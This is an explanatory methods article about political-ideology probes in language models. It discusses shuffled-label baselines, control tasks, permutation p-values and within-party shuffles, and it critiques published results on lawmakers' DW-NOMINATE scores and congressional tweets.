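# Control tasks, selectivity and random baselines for probes of political ideology in language models

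## What an ideology probe measures and why its score needs a baseline

An ideology probe is a small statistical model that predicts a political label, such as a lawmaker's party or voting record, from the numbers a language model computes while processing text. Training changes only the probe, not the language model. Researchers use these probes to learn whether a language model separates left from right internally, where in the network the separation appears, and whether they can monitor or change it. If a probe can predict the label for examples it was not trained on, the label is *decodable* from the language model's internal numbers.

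Published ideology probes score well, with rank correlations around 0.85 or classification accuracies around 0.9, but these scores are hard to interpret alone. They may reflect something the language model learned about politics, something the probe learned in its own training, or names and words in the input that reveal the answer. A baseline is the score that the same procedure reaches after the researcher removes one of these causes. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in a model's training data, states the consensus of the probing literature that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control.

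### Activations, layers and heads

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, which update these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, several attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, a small network processes the result, and the layer adds both outputs to a running vector called the residual stream. An *activation* is the vector the model computes at a given layer, attention head and token.

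Anyone who builds a probe has to choose which of the model's vectors to read. Llama-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. Its residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, and each head's vector has 128. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, trained a separate probe on every head. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained one probe per layer on the residual stream of the related Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, read at the last token of each text. The choice of token also matters, because the vector at a politician's surname and the vector six words later can encode different information. Kim and colleagues do not specify the token in their main text, so anyone repeating the work will have to find it in the code.

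### How a probe learns and how researchers score it

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a coefficient and adds up the results. For a numerical label, such as an ideology score, the usual method is ridge regression. With x for the activation of example i, y for its true score and θ for the coefficients, ridge regression picks the θ that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

The sum measures the prediction errors. The added term penalises large coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a label with two classes, such as party, logistic regression passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve that returns a probability, and picks the coefficients that make the observed labels most probable. In both cases the coefficients define a direction in activation space. If the probe works, liberal examples lie towards one end of that direction and conservative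 examples towards the other.

A good fit on the training examples proves little, because a probe with many coefficients can fit even random scores fairly well. An ordinary regression with 128 coefficients, fitted to 276 lawmakers, will explain about 46 per cent of the variation in random scores. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, in which they divide the examples into folds, train on some, predict the rest, and rotate until each fold has served as the test. Overfitting shrinks as the number of examples grows relative to the number of coefficients. Tam's probe at layer 18 had 190,491 tweets for 4,096 coefficients, and its score fell only from 0.945 to 0.935 under cross-validation.

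Those two figures are AUC values. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random Republican text above a random Democratic one, and guessing would give 0.5. For numerical labels, the usual measure is the Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted ranking with the true one. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

### Where the political labels come from

Party is the simplest label. Tam labeled each tweet by a sitting member of Congress with its author's party. This identifies the author's party accurately but describes the text only loosely. For example, Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus" tweet is labeled Republican although nothing in it is partisan.

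DW-NOMINATE is a finer measure that gives each US lawmaker a score from about -1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), estimated from roll-call votes. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal invented the method, which places every legislator on a line together with the yea and nay outcomes of every vote and assumes that legislators tend to vote for the nearer outcome. An algorithm then searches for the positions that make the recorded votes most likely. *NOMINATE and American Political Development* (Everson, Valelly and colleagues, 2016) explains the procedure and notes that a single dimension accounts for about 83 per cent of individual votes, while a second adds only two percentage points.

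Scholars interpret the score differently. Lewis, Lo and colleagues, in *DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors*, read the first dimension as government intervention in the economy, or liberal against conservative. Some scholars discussed by Everson and colleagues think the scores also reflect organised conflict between parties, which need not be about ideas. According to Voteview's *Member Ideology Data* (2021), the standard estimate assumes that a member holds one position for a whole career, so even a probe that matches it perfectly captures nothing about how a politician's position changed.

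Party has also become a better predictor of a member's ideology score. According to Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* (2022), 144 House Republicans in the early 1970s were less conservative than the most conservative Democrat. That overlap has since disappeared. The average House Republican's score rose from 0.25 to nearly 0.51, while the average House Democrat's fell from about -0.31 to -0.38. For a recent Congress, then, anyone who knows a member's party can largely predict the member's score.

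Slant ratings of news outlets supply labels outside Congress. Ad Fontes Media, a US rating company, has panels of at least three analysts score individual articles, with left, centre and right equally represented on each panel. It then combines those scores into a position for the outlet, which is therefore based on judgements of published text rather than on roll-call votes.

### The probes of Kim, Evans and Schein

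Kim and colleagues took their labels from the 116th Congress, which sat from 2019 to 2021, before Llama 2's training data ends. The labels covered 552 people: 449 who sat in the House at some point, 102 senators and the president. The researchers wrote one prompt per person, changing only the name. The user's part read "Generate a statement by [NAME], a politician in the United States", and they began the model's answer with "In 2019, [NAME] said that".

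They ran the prompts through three open models, Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, and recorded the activation of every head. They then trained a ridge probe on each of the 1,024 heads in each model. To test the probes, they split the lawmakers at random into two halves of 276, trained on one half and predicted the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the two Spearman correlations. Many heads in the middle layers reached about 0.8. The best single head reached 0.854 in Llama, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna.

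The probes also transferred to news outlets without retraining. When Kim and colleagues averaged the 32 best heads and applied them to prompts that named 400 outlets, the predictions correlated with the Ad Fontes ratings at 0.798, 0.764 and 0.720.

### Rival explanations of a high score

**The probe fitted the labels itself.** A probe is a learning machine, and its score mixes what the activations hold with what the probe can work out from labelled examples. Cross-validation stops plain memorising where each person occurs once, as in the lawmaker prompts, since a held-out name is new to the probe. It does not stop it in a set of tweets if the same member's messages fall on both sides of the split. The probe can then learn to recognise authors and attach a party to each. Several baselines bear on this:

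- a *shuffled-label baseline* repeats the procedure after randomly permuting the labels. Kim and colleagues did this and got about 0.15;
- a *control task* gives each author, word or outlet one fixed random label, which only memorising can recover. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced it in 2019, along with *selectivity*, the real score minus the control score;
- limits on capacity keep the probe too simple to do much work of its own (Kim and colleagues found no consistent gain from non-linear probes);
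- *codelength* counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, so that a property which takes a great deal of learning to extract costs more.

Papers commonly report the score of their best probe in the abstract, but when 1,024 probes are trained, some will do well by luck. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reports a highest accuracy of 0.90, at head 19 of layer 30 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Kim and colleagues chose both λ and the best head using the same cross-validated correlation that they then reported, which makes the figure somewhat optimistic. The effect is probably small, because the tenth-best head in Llama still reaches 0.837, and an average over 512 heads, half the network, reaches 0.848. The right baseline repeats the whole search with shuffled labels and keeps the best head from that search. Researchers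 can also pick the head on one set of lawmakers and score it on another.

**The probe may have decoded party or author instead of ideology.** Suppose two parties are the same size and their members' ideology scores never overlap. A predictor that separates the parties perfectly but orders the members of each at random has a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the true scores. If it gives everyone in a party the same value, the correlation is 0.87. The best heads of Kim and colleagues reach 0.85. A ridge probe almost never gives two people exactly the same value, so 0.75 is the fairer comparison. The result therefore suggests some ordering within the parties, but the overall correlation doesn't show how much. A *within-party shuffle*, which permutes ideology scores only among members of the same party, tests for this ordering directly. If the probe might be recognizing authors, the remedy is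 a *grouped split*, which keeps all texts by one author or outlet in either the training set or the test set.

**The input text can already reveal the party.** Tweets contain slogans, hashtags and the names of opponents, so a simple word counter can sort many of them by party. Even a name alone hints at gender and ethnicity, which can correlate with party. A *text-only baseline* trains a classifier on the words or characters of the input, without using the language model. *Excess Separability* requires both a random-label task and the strongest text-only classifier that can be built from surface differences, because neither control can replace the other.

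When prompts are built around politicians, the model may also associate a name with a party whatever the task. A *name-only control* tests for this by keeping the name and asking for something non-political. If the probe scores as well on these prompts, it is detecting an association with the person, and the instruction to speak as that person adds little.

**The language model learned a political representation.** Researchers usually hope for this explanation, and it gains support as the others fail. The transfer to news outlets supports it, since a probe that had picked up only quirks of lawmakers' names should not rank newspapers. But a model that had only learned which names occur near "Republican" and which near "Democrat" could place Fox News as readily as a senator. Kim and colleagues also raise the concern that the models might have memorised the DW-NOMINATE scores, which are probably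 in their training data. Memorised scores for lawmakers would not by themselves yield ratings for outlets, so the transfer result is stronger evidence against memorisation than against simple partisan association.

### Decodable, learned, used

Papers on probes tend to slide between three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

Ideology is *decodable* if a probe predicts it on held-out examples better than the relevant baselines do. This is a claim about correlation. It is also asymmetric, because when a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in another form or at another layer.

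The claim that training put the information there is stronger. *Before the Choice* (2026), which sets out standards of evidence for claims about what language models represent, points out that in a deterministic model the complete input constrains every later activation. The hidden vectors therefore hold no information absent from the input, and a study has to establish how the network has reorganised that information. Even a network with random weights turns different texts into different vectors, and a probe may recover quite a lot from them. An *untrained-model baseline* is a probe's score on activations from the same architecture with random weights. The gap between the trained and untrained scores should be wide for the lawmaker prompts, because a name contains no voting record and random weights cannot supply one. It should be narrower for tweets, because the partisan words are in the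 input and the untrained network preserves some trace of them.

A high probe score does not show that the model *uses* the information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, note that a representation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never read. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues (2021), cited in *Before the Choice*, found that probes can score highly on properties a model does not need for its task. Evidence of use has to come from intervention. In amnesic probing, for example, the researcher subtracts from each activation the part that lies along the probe's direction and checks whether the model's output changes. A clear change indicates use, provided the subtraction has not damaged something else. An unchanged output is only weak evidence against use because, as Barez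 and colleagues warn, the network may hold the same information in a second place. Kim and colleagues and Tam both also steered generated text along their probe directions, which is evidence about use but does not establish what produced the probe's score.

Llama 3.1 correctly identified the party of a tweet's author 64.4 per cent of the time when asked directly, while Tam's probe reached an AUC of 0.945. Tam takes the gap as a sign that the model encodes much more partisan information than its answers show, and uses it implicitly in framing and tone. Tam acknowledges that the two measures are on different scales. But the probe also learned what separates the parties from a training set of labelled tweets, which the prompted model did not have. A text-only classifier trained on the same tweets and labels would show how much of the 0.945 that advantage can explain.

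## Shuffling the labels to find the chance score

A probe trained on meaningless labels still gets some score. To find that score, a researcher keeps the activations as they are, shuffles the labels at random, and repeats every step that produced the published score. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes this as a test of whether a classifier has found a real class structure in the data. Computational biologists were already using the test widely when the paper was written.

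For the lawmaker prompts, a shuffle might give Ilhan Omar the voting score of Mike Lee, and Lee the score of Susan Collins. This changes only which score is paired with which activation. The 552 activations and 552 scores stay the same, so the scores still split into a liberal and a conservative cluster.

### The procedure

For a probe like that of Kim and colleagues, who searched over attention heads, the steps are as follows.

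1. Run the full search with the true labels and record the best score.
2. Permute the labels at random and attach the same permuted list to the activations of every head.
3. Run the full search again on the permuted labels, with every penalty strength λ, every head and every fold, and record the best score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a fresh permutation each time, m times in all.
5. Count the shuffled runs whose best score equals or exceeds the true one. Call this number b. The p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

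Step 3 has to repeat the search over all 1,024 heads on the shuffled labels, because the published head was selected as the best of 1,024. The shortcut of refitting only that head (head 18 of layer 15, in Llama) gives the chance score of a head named in advance. Tuning can also raise the best score obtained by chance, so the shuffled runs need to try the same values of λ as the original. Kim and colleagues tried seven values between 0 and 1,000, and Llama's best head ranged from 0.818 with no penalty to 0.854 at λ = 1, the value they kept. For a probe on the residual stream, the search in step 3 runs over layers instead of heads.

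The language model only has to run once, however many times the labels are shuffled, because shuffling does not change the activations. Ridge regression reduces the compute further because its predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the training labels. A researcher can compute that matrix once for each head, fold and λ, then multiply it by a thousand permuted label lists in one operation. Logistic regression has no such shortcut, so each shuffle requires a new fit.

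### From shuffled scores to a p-value

A single shuffle gives one chance score but doesn't show how much chance scores vary. It also can't give a p-value below 1/2. If the labels have no link to the activations, the true pairing is just another random pairing, so its score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of the true score and the m shuffled scores. The probability that b or fewer shuffled scores match or beat the true score is therefore (b + 1)/(m + 1), which is at least 1/2 when m = 1.

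With one shuffle, the smallest p-value this formula can give is 1/2. It takes 19 shuffles to reach 0.05 and 999 to reach 0.001. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) probed language models for the locations and populations of cities and countries. They permuted their labels ten times and reported the mean. Ten runs give a usable average, but they could not have given a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

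Many researchers compute b/m instead, because they treat the shuffled runs as an estimate of how often chance would do as well. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that this understates the p-value by about 1/m and produces too many false positives. Their formula for the false-positive rate at a threshold α is (⌊mα⌋ + 1)/(m + 1), where the brackets mean rounding down. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 5 per cent, the false-positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5 per cent.

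The added ones in the correct formula stand for the true labelling, which is one of the possible permutations. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the formula for permutations that are all distinct and differ from the original, and notes that including the original labelling among the random draws gives the same answer. Shuffles drawn independently can repeat, and the formula then slightly overstates the p-value. The difference is negligible with 552 lawmakers because there are so many possible orderings.

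The error in b/m matters most when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing can remove a zero. Similarly, with 1,000 permutations for each of 1,024 attention heads, about one head will get a p-value of zero even if none carries any signal.

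Applying the correct formula to each head separately is valid but takes many shuffles. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, would require at least 20,479 shuffles before any of the 1,024 heads could pass. Comparing the best true score with the best score from each shuffle avoids the need for this correction, because each run already includes the search over heads. Researchers can also compare every other head's true score with these shuffled maxima, which keeps the chance that any head passes by luck at the chosen level.

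### The permuted scores of Kim, Evans and Schein

Kim and colleagues used random permutation to answer a specific worry, that 1,024 heads might hold enough information for a linear probe to fit any systematic label. They report these cross-validated figures:

| Model | Correlation, true labels | Correlation, permuted labels | Difference | R², true labels | R², permuted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
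| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 0.152 | 0.702 | 0.821 | 0.019 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 | 0.140 | 0.706 | 0.832 | 0.025 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 | 0.156 | 0.705 | 0.830 | 0.012 |

R² is the share of variation in the scores that the probe predicts. Each difference is the probe's result with the real labels minus its result with shuffled labels. Kim and colleagues do not calculate these differences. They are not selectivity, which is calculated using a control task that assigns random labels in another way.

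The margin of 0.70 shows that the heads do not let a linear probe predict arbitrary labels for people it has not seen, which settles the question Kim and colleagues asked. But the paper doesn't report a p-value or the number of permutations, so a reader can't tell whether each permuted figure comes from one shuffle or an average over several. The omission matters little with a margin this wide, but it would matter for a probe that scored 0.20 or 0.25.

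### Why chance is 0.15 and not 0

Kim and colleagues describe a correlation of 0.15 as chance performance, although two unrelated rankings have an expected correlation of zero. They do not explain the number. A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests that it comes from picking the best head.

A chance correlation across n people typically differs from zero by about 1/√(n − 1), its standard error. Each test fold has 276 lawmakers, so the standard error is about 0.060. The reported score is the average of two folds. If the folds were independent, the standard error of that average would be 0.060/√2, or about 0.043.

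The two scores are not quite independent, because each half of the lawmakers is used to train the probe that predicts the other half. A chance resemblance between the halves will push both scores in the same direction. The true standard error therefore lies between 0.043 and 0.060.

Choosing the best of 1,024 heads raises the chance score. If the heads' chance scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest would lie, on average, about 3.25 standard errors above the mean, which is between 0.14 and 0.20. The three scores from permuted labels run from 0.140 to 0.156, at the lower end of that range.

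They should fall at the lower end, because heads are not independent draws either. The heads read the same residual stream and their probes train on the same shuffled labels, so a permutation that happens to give one head a high score will often do the same for its neighbours. If the 1,024 heads varied only as much as 100 independent ones, the best score would be about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, between 0.11 and 0.15. This calculation is too coarse to determine the effective number of independent heads. It also shows that a single shuffle gives a noisy estimate, since the maximum varies by 0.015 to 0.02 from one permutation to the next.

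All of this assumes that 0.15 is the best head's score, which Kim and colleagues do not state. The other readings are less plausible, because an average over all heads would be near zero, and a head fixed in advance would have had to score at least 2.3 standard errors above zero in all three models. For the transformed ideology scores in the same table, they do state that the figures come from the best-performing heads. The small positive R² values also suggest that the best head was selected, because a probe trained on noise usually predicts held-out people slightly worse than the plain average does, which makes R² negative.

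The margin of 0.70 is not a corrected correlation, because the 0.15 is what selection produces when there is no signal. With the true labels, the top heads score almost alike and selection adds far less, partly because sampling error shrinks as a correlation approaches 1.

The chance score of 0.15 does not apply to other statistics in the same paper. Kim and colleagues also averaged the predictions of the 32 best heads and reached 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885, but they do not report a score with shuffled labels for those averages, and it could be much higher than 0.15. Each of the 32 heads would have been selected for a small chance correlation with the shuffled labels, and averaging their predictions would strengthen that correlation by cancelling noise. If the heads were otherwise unrelated, and the same folds were used to choose and score them, the average would reach roughly 0.5 on shuffled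 labels. Real heads overlap a great deal, so the actual chance score must be lower, and 0.87 would very probably still exceed it. Measuring the margin would require shuffling the labels and repeating the selection of 32 heads.

### When the shuffled score falls to zero

*Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) repeated the lawmaker experiment with the same Congress, two folds and λ, and matched the Llama-2 score of 0.854 exactly. But with shuffled labels, the probes' correlation fell to "approximately zero", not 0.15.

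The two results are probably compatible. Under shuffled labels, some heads score a little above zero and others a little below, so the average over heads is about zero while the best head reaches about 0.15. Nourji does not specify whether the reported figure is the average or the best head's score, or how many shuffles produced it. If it is the best head's score, it contradicts Kim and colleagues and would be hard to explain, since the highest of a thousand random numbers centred on zero is almost never zero.

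This ambiguity matters because Nourji takes the collapse to zero as evidence that the real scores are not an artefact of fitting probes to many heads. An average over heads can't show that, because averaging removes the advantage of picking the best one. The conclusion still holds, because the weakest best-head score in the study, 0.415 for members of the European Parliament in Llama-2, is well above the maximum of about 0.18 that selection alone should produce with 695 politicians, by the calculation above.

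Nourji also used shuffled labels to check how similar the rankings of heads are between legislatures. The study ranks all heads by how well they predict ideology, and with shuffled labels those rankings correlated at less than 0.25. This baseline is useful because it would again be wrong to expect a chance value of zero. If the 1,024 heads were independent, the standard error of the correlation would be only about 0.03, so a value near 0.25 would suggest that the chance scores of different heads are correlated. In the paper's heatmaps, "Random" refers to a name-only control with real ideology scores, not to the shuffle.

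Researchers can more easily get a chance score that matches its theoretical value when they choose and score the probe on separate data. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) did this for a non-political task in *Knowing Before Answering*. They trained probes to classify whether the documents supplied with a question were sufficient to answer it, insufficient or contradictory, so guessing gives an accuracy of one third. They used 70 per cent of the questions for training, chose the layer on another 10 per cent, and scored the probe on the remaining 20 per cent, or 1,435 examples.

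With the true labels, the 13 language models in Huq and colleagues' random-label control scored between 0.69 and 0.91. After shuffling, they averaged 0.332, with a standard deviation of 0.013. Pure guessing on 1,435 three-way examples would produce about the same spread (0.012), so there is no sign that selection raised the scores. Huq and colleagues do not describe how they picked the layer in the shuffled runs, or how many shuffles they used. Still, the contrast with the lawmaker probes illustrates that when a probe is chosen on one set of examples and scored on another, luck on the first set does not raise its score on the second. With only 552 lawmakers, a third set would leave fewer for training, which is presumably why few political probes have one.

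### Subtracting the shuffled score

Some papers subtract the shuffled accuracy from the true accuracy and report the difference as their main result. Liétard and colleagues did this for a probe that had to predict whether two countries share a border, subtracting a shuffled accuracy of 0.49 to 0.52 from a true accuracy of 0.81 to 0.87. Following Hewitt and Liang, they call the shuffle a control task and the difference "selectivity". Neither term applies in its stricter sense, because they permuted labels across individual examples. A reader who compares selectivity figures between papers has to check how each paper randomized the labels.

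For numerical targets, Liétard and colleagues used a ratio, one minus the true error divided by the shuffled error. A value of 0 means that the probe does no better than on shuffled labels, and a negative value means that it does worse. One of their linear probes for country populations scored -0.24, which showed that it was useless on held-out countries. The ratio alone can mislead. In the same column, GPT-2 had the best value of the six language models, 0.37, although its error on the true task was the largest. Its ratio was high because its shuffled error was unusually large as well. Both scores therefore belong in the table next to any difference or ratio.

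### What a low p-value establishes

A permutation test can reject only the hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the activations. Rejecting it means that something the language model encodes about the input is associated with the label, but it doesn't show what that something is. A probe that predicted ideology from gender, ethnicity or party alone would also pass the test.

With a large data set, the hypothesis is also very easy to reject. Tam's probe of congressional tweets had 190,491 examples. If the two parties contributed equally and the tweets were independent, the AUC on shuffled labels would average 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.0013, so a score of 0.51 would already be overwhelming evidence of a link. Comparing the score with shuffled labels therefore makes 0.945 no more informative than 0.6, and other baselines are needed to judge the size of the score.

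Tweets are also not independent of one another. Phipson and Smyth note that a permutation test assumes the observations are independent and follow the same distribution when the null hypothesis is true. Shuffling the labels tweet by tweet gives a single senator a mix of Republican and Democratic labels, which breaks the link between author and party as well as the link between content and party. A probe that only recognised authors would therefore beat this baseline easily, unless the researcher used a grouped split. To detect such a probe, the researcher has to give all of an author's tweets the same random label, as in a control task.

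Another robustness check by Kim and colleagues shows how far a score can exceed chance without reflecting a ranking by ideology. They replaced each ideology score y with sin(10y), a wave that rises and falls about three times between -1 and +1, so scores that were close together can end up far apart. The best heads still reached 0.551, 0.534 and 0.558. Kim and colleagues call this performance poor. It is poor compared with 0.85, but it is more than three times the shuffled score.

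Party is a likely reason. The wave scrambles the order within each party more than the difference between the parties. It moves the average House Democrat from about -0.38 to +0.61 and the average House Republican from about 0.51 to -0.93. A probe that detected only party membership could therefore recover part of the transformed ranking. An ordinary shuffle also mixes the parties, so it cannot show whether a probe detects ideology or only party. Testing that requires shuffling the labels within each party.

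## Shuffling within parties to separate party from ideology

A probe that had learned only which names go with which party would easily beat a full shuffle, because a full shuffle mixes the parties. Evidence that a probe orders lawmakers by ideology therefore has to come from comparisons within a party. For example, the probe should place Joe Manchin to the right of Elizabeth Warren, and Susan Collins to the left of Mike Lee.

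### What party alone can score

Suppose a Congress has two parties of equal size, and every Democrat's ideology score is below every Republican's. Ranking the members from most liberal to most conservative and dividing each rank by the number of members spreads the ranks evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. The average Democrat has a rank of 1/4 and the average Republican has a rank of 3/4. Each is 1/4 from the overall average, so the variance between the parties is 1/16. Party therefore accounts for (1/16)/(1/12), or three quarters, of the variance in ranks.

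A probe that outputs only party, with one value for all Democrats and another for all Republicans, has a Spearman correlation of √3/2 ≈ 0.866 with the true scores, which is the square root of the share of rank variance explained by party.

A probe that gets every party right but orders the members of each party at random does worse. Its predicted ranks also have a variance of 1/12, but they vary with the true ranks only through party. The covariance is therefore 1/16, and the correlation is (1/16)/(1/12) = 0.75.

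Unequal party sizes change these values very little. If a share p of the members are Democrats, party accounts for 3p(1 − p) of the variance in ranks. A split of 55 to 45 gives 0.862 and 0.743, and the 116th Congress was more evenly divided.

The best single heads of Kim and colleagues fall just short of 0.866, but 0.75 is the fairer comparison for ridge probes, which rarely give two people the same value. If such a probe separates the parties perfectly, its overall correlation is 0.75 + 0.25r, where r is the average Spearman correlation within the two parties. Solving for r gives these values:

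| Model | Best head | Implied r | Average of 32 heads | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 0.42 | 0.870 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 | 0.38 | 0.864 | 0.46 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 | 0.44 | 0.885 | 0.54 |

Luck is unlikely to explain the single heads' scores. With two test folds of 276 lawmakers, a head that encoded only party would typically score within about 0.011 of 0.75, and the best of 1,024 such heads would reach about 0.785. The probes therefore seem to order lawmakers within their parties to some degree.

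How well the probes order lawmakers within each party is less certain, because the implied values assume that no lawmaker lands on the wrong side. A probe that misplaced some members would need a stronger ordering within the parties to reach the same total. The ordering also may not be ideological. Gender, region, seniority or the strength of a name's association with its party may correlate with the scores inside a party. If Susan Collins appears alongside Democrats in the training text more often than Mike Lee does, a probe that measures only partisan association will still put the two in the right order.

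### How much of the ideology score party explains

Kim and colleagues also report R² values of 0.82 to 0.83. Party affects R² more than it affects a measure based on ranks, because R² uses the scores themselves and so reflects the full width of the gap between the parties. The relevant comparison is the share of variance that party explains, which is the variance of the party averages, weighted by party size, divided by the total variance.

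Kim and colleagues do not report the share. Calculating it exactly for the 116th Congress requires each member's score, which is in the member file that Voteview distributes. Voteview's *Polarization in Congress* gives party averages by chamber and Congress, but these do not show how much members' scores vary within each party.

Published summaries of nearby Congresses allow an estimate of how much of the variance in ideology scores party explains. *How Congress Became a Partisan Battlefield* (2026), an example paper for a data analysis course, reports average Voteview scores of -0.386 for House Democrats and 0.527 for House Republicans in the most recent Congress it covers. For the 2020s, it reports a 90th percentile of -0.238 for Democrats and a 10th percentile of 0.307 for Republicans. If scores within each party are normally distributed, those percentiles imply standard deviations of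 about 0.12 and 0.17. The variance is then about 0.21 between the parties and 0.02 within them, so party explains roughly 90 per cent of the total.

This estimate leaves out the Senate and comes from the two Congresses after the 116th, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact spreads. The same paper gives standard deviations of 0.167 and 0.177 for all House members since 1947, a period with many conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans. Even with those wider spreads, party would explain about 87 per cent of the variance.

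A predictor that gave every lawmaker their party's average score would therefore have a higher R² than the best probes. A probe that detects only party could reach an R² of 0.82, so that result is no evidence that a probe orders lawmakers correctly within each party. The Spearman correlation is more informative because converting scores to ranks removes the gap between the two parties' scores.

### The cubed and wave-shaped labels

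Besides shuffling the ideology scores, Kim and colleagues trained probes on two transformed versions of the score y, its cube and the wave sin(10y). The best heads gave these results:

| Model | Spearman, y³ | R², y³ | Spearman, sin(10y) | R², sin(10y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.842 | 0.613 | 0.551 | 0.298 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.841 | 0.601 | 0.534 | 0.260 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.860 | 0.626 | 0.558 | 0.303 |

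Cubing preserves the order of the lawmakers, so the Spearman correlations hardly change. R² falls, as one would expect if the activations follow the original scale more closely than the cubed one.

Cubing also makes party less important. It moves an average Democrat from -0.38 to -0.05 and an average Republican from 0.51 to 0.13, while a very conservative Republican at 0.8 moves to 0.51. Under the same normal approximation, party explains about 50 to 56 per cent of the variance in the cubed scores, depending on how widely Republicans are spread. The probes explain 60 to 63 per cent, which suggests they capture some differences within parties, particularly among Republicans. However, the margin is small and might disappear if the calculation used the real scores.

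The wave has opposite signs at the two party centres, so party alone predicts part of the transformed score. Because members are spread around those centres, the party averages of the transformed score are closer together than its values at the centres, at roughly +0.3 for Democrats and between -0.2 and -0.3 for Republicans. Party alone would then explain about 14 to 19 per cent of the variance, compared with 26 to 30 per cent for the probes.

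Ordinary left-right ordering can supply more. The wave falls steadily from +1 to -1 between scores of -0.47 and -0.16, where about three quarters of Democrats lie under the normal approximation. It therefore only reverses the order of the scores in that range, and a linear probe can do the same by changing the sign of its coefficients.

The scores of 0.53 to 0.56 therefore overstate how well the probes fit an arbitrary label, which makes sin(10y) a weak test of their capacity. A faster wave, such as sin(40y), would bring both party averages close to zero and break up the long falling stretch among Democrats. Researchers who keep the original wave can at least subtract each party's average from the transformed scores before training.

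### Running a within-party shuffle

A within-party shuffle follows the same steps as a full shuffle, including the search over every head, except that the researcher first assigns every lawmaker to a party and then permutes the scores separately among Democrats and Republicans within each fold. To beat the shuffled runs, a probe needs information about the scores beyond party.

Party assignments need a rule for members who switched parties or served as independents. Pew Research Center classed switchers by the label they held longest in a given Congress, and independents by the party they caucused with. It made an exception for Justin Amash, who left the Republicans in mid-2019 and mostly caucused with neither party for the rest of the 116th Congress. Since he is the only such member, leaving him out is simplest. Voteview's file can also give a party switcher more than one identification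 number, so the researcher should check that nobody appears twice with different scores.

The shuffled runs should still score highly, because the permuted scores keep the gap between the parties. A head that separates the parties perfectly would average 0.75 in these runs, so the true result could be at most 0.25 higher. Even a clear ordering within parties will therefore look like a small improvement.

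Within-party correlations are easier to interpret. Using the probe's predictions for the held-out lawmakers, the researcher calculates the Spearman correlation separately among Democrats and among Republicans, averages each over the folds and reports both. If a probe detects only party, both averages should be zero. With about 138 members of each party in a test fold, the standard error of each average is about 0.06, and the best of 1,024 heads could reach 0.2 by chance. If the researcher chooses the head by its within-party correlation, they must use the same selection method in the shuffled runs.

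The activations may encode ideological differences within parties even when the within-party correlation is low. If party explains 90 per cent of the variance in the training scores, fitting anything else does little to reduce the ridge regression loss. A fairer test subtracts each party's average score, calculated on the training fold, and trains the probe to predict the remainder.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) provide a precedent in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a study of reasoning in language models. They took the activations that a model computes while writing out its reasoning and copied them, one at a time, into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by whether the second run then gave the correct answer. A linear probe learned to predict that label.

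Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the probe could have scored well just by detecting position. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position, separately in each fold. This preserved each position's success rate, just as shuffling within parties preserves each party's set of scores. Across 25 tasks, the AUC for Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.836 with the true labels and 0.552 with the shuffled ones. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the averages were 0.796 and 0.532. Position alone therefore raised the AUC only a few points above the chance level of 0.5.

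Probes scored higher with the true labels than with shuffled labels on every task in both models, though in one case by only 0.042. Mehrafarin and Konstas call this difference selectivity, but here the term means the true-label score minus the shuffled-label score.

Researchers can restrict the shuffle further, for example to members of the same party and gender, or the same party and chamber. Each restriction rules out another explanation but leaves fewer people to shuffle. With the 102 senators in Kim and colleagues' data, each test fold would have only about 25 per party.

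### Within-party results so far

No published study of political probes appears to report a within-party shuffle or a within-party correlation. Kim and colleagues plot predicted against true scores and label several moderates, including Manchin and Collins, but they give no statistic for either party alone. Nourji shuffled scores across all legislators and also reports how often the best head predicted the correct sign of the score. In a recent Congress, that is nearly the same as how often it identified the correct party.

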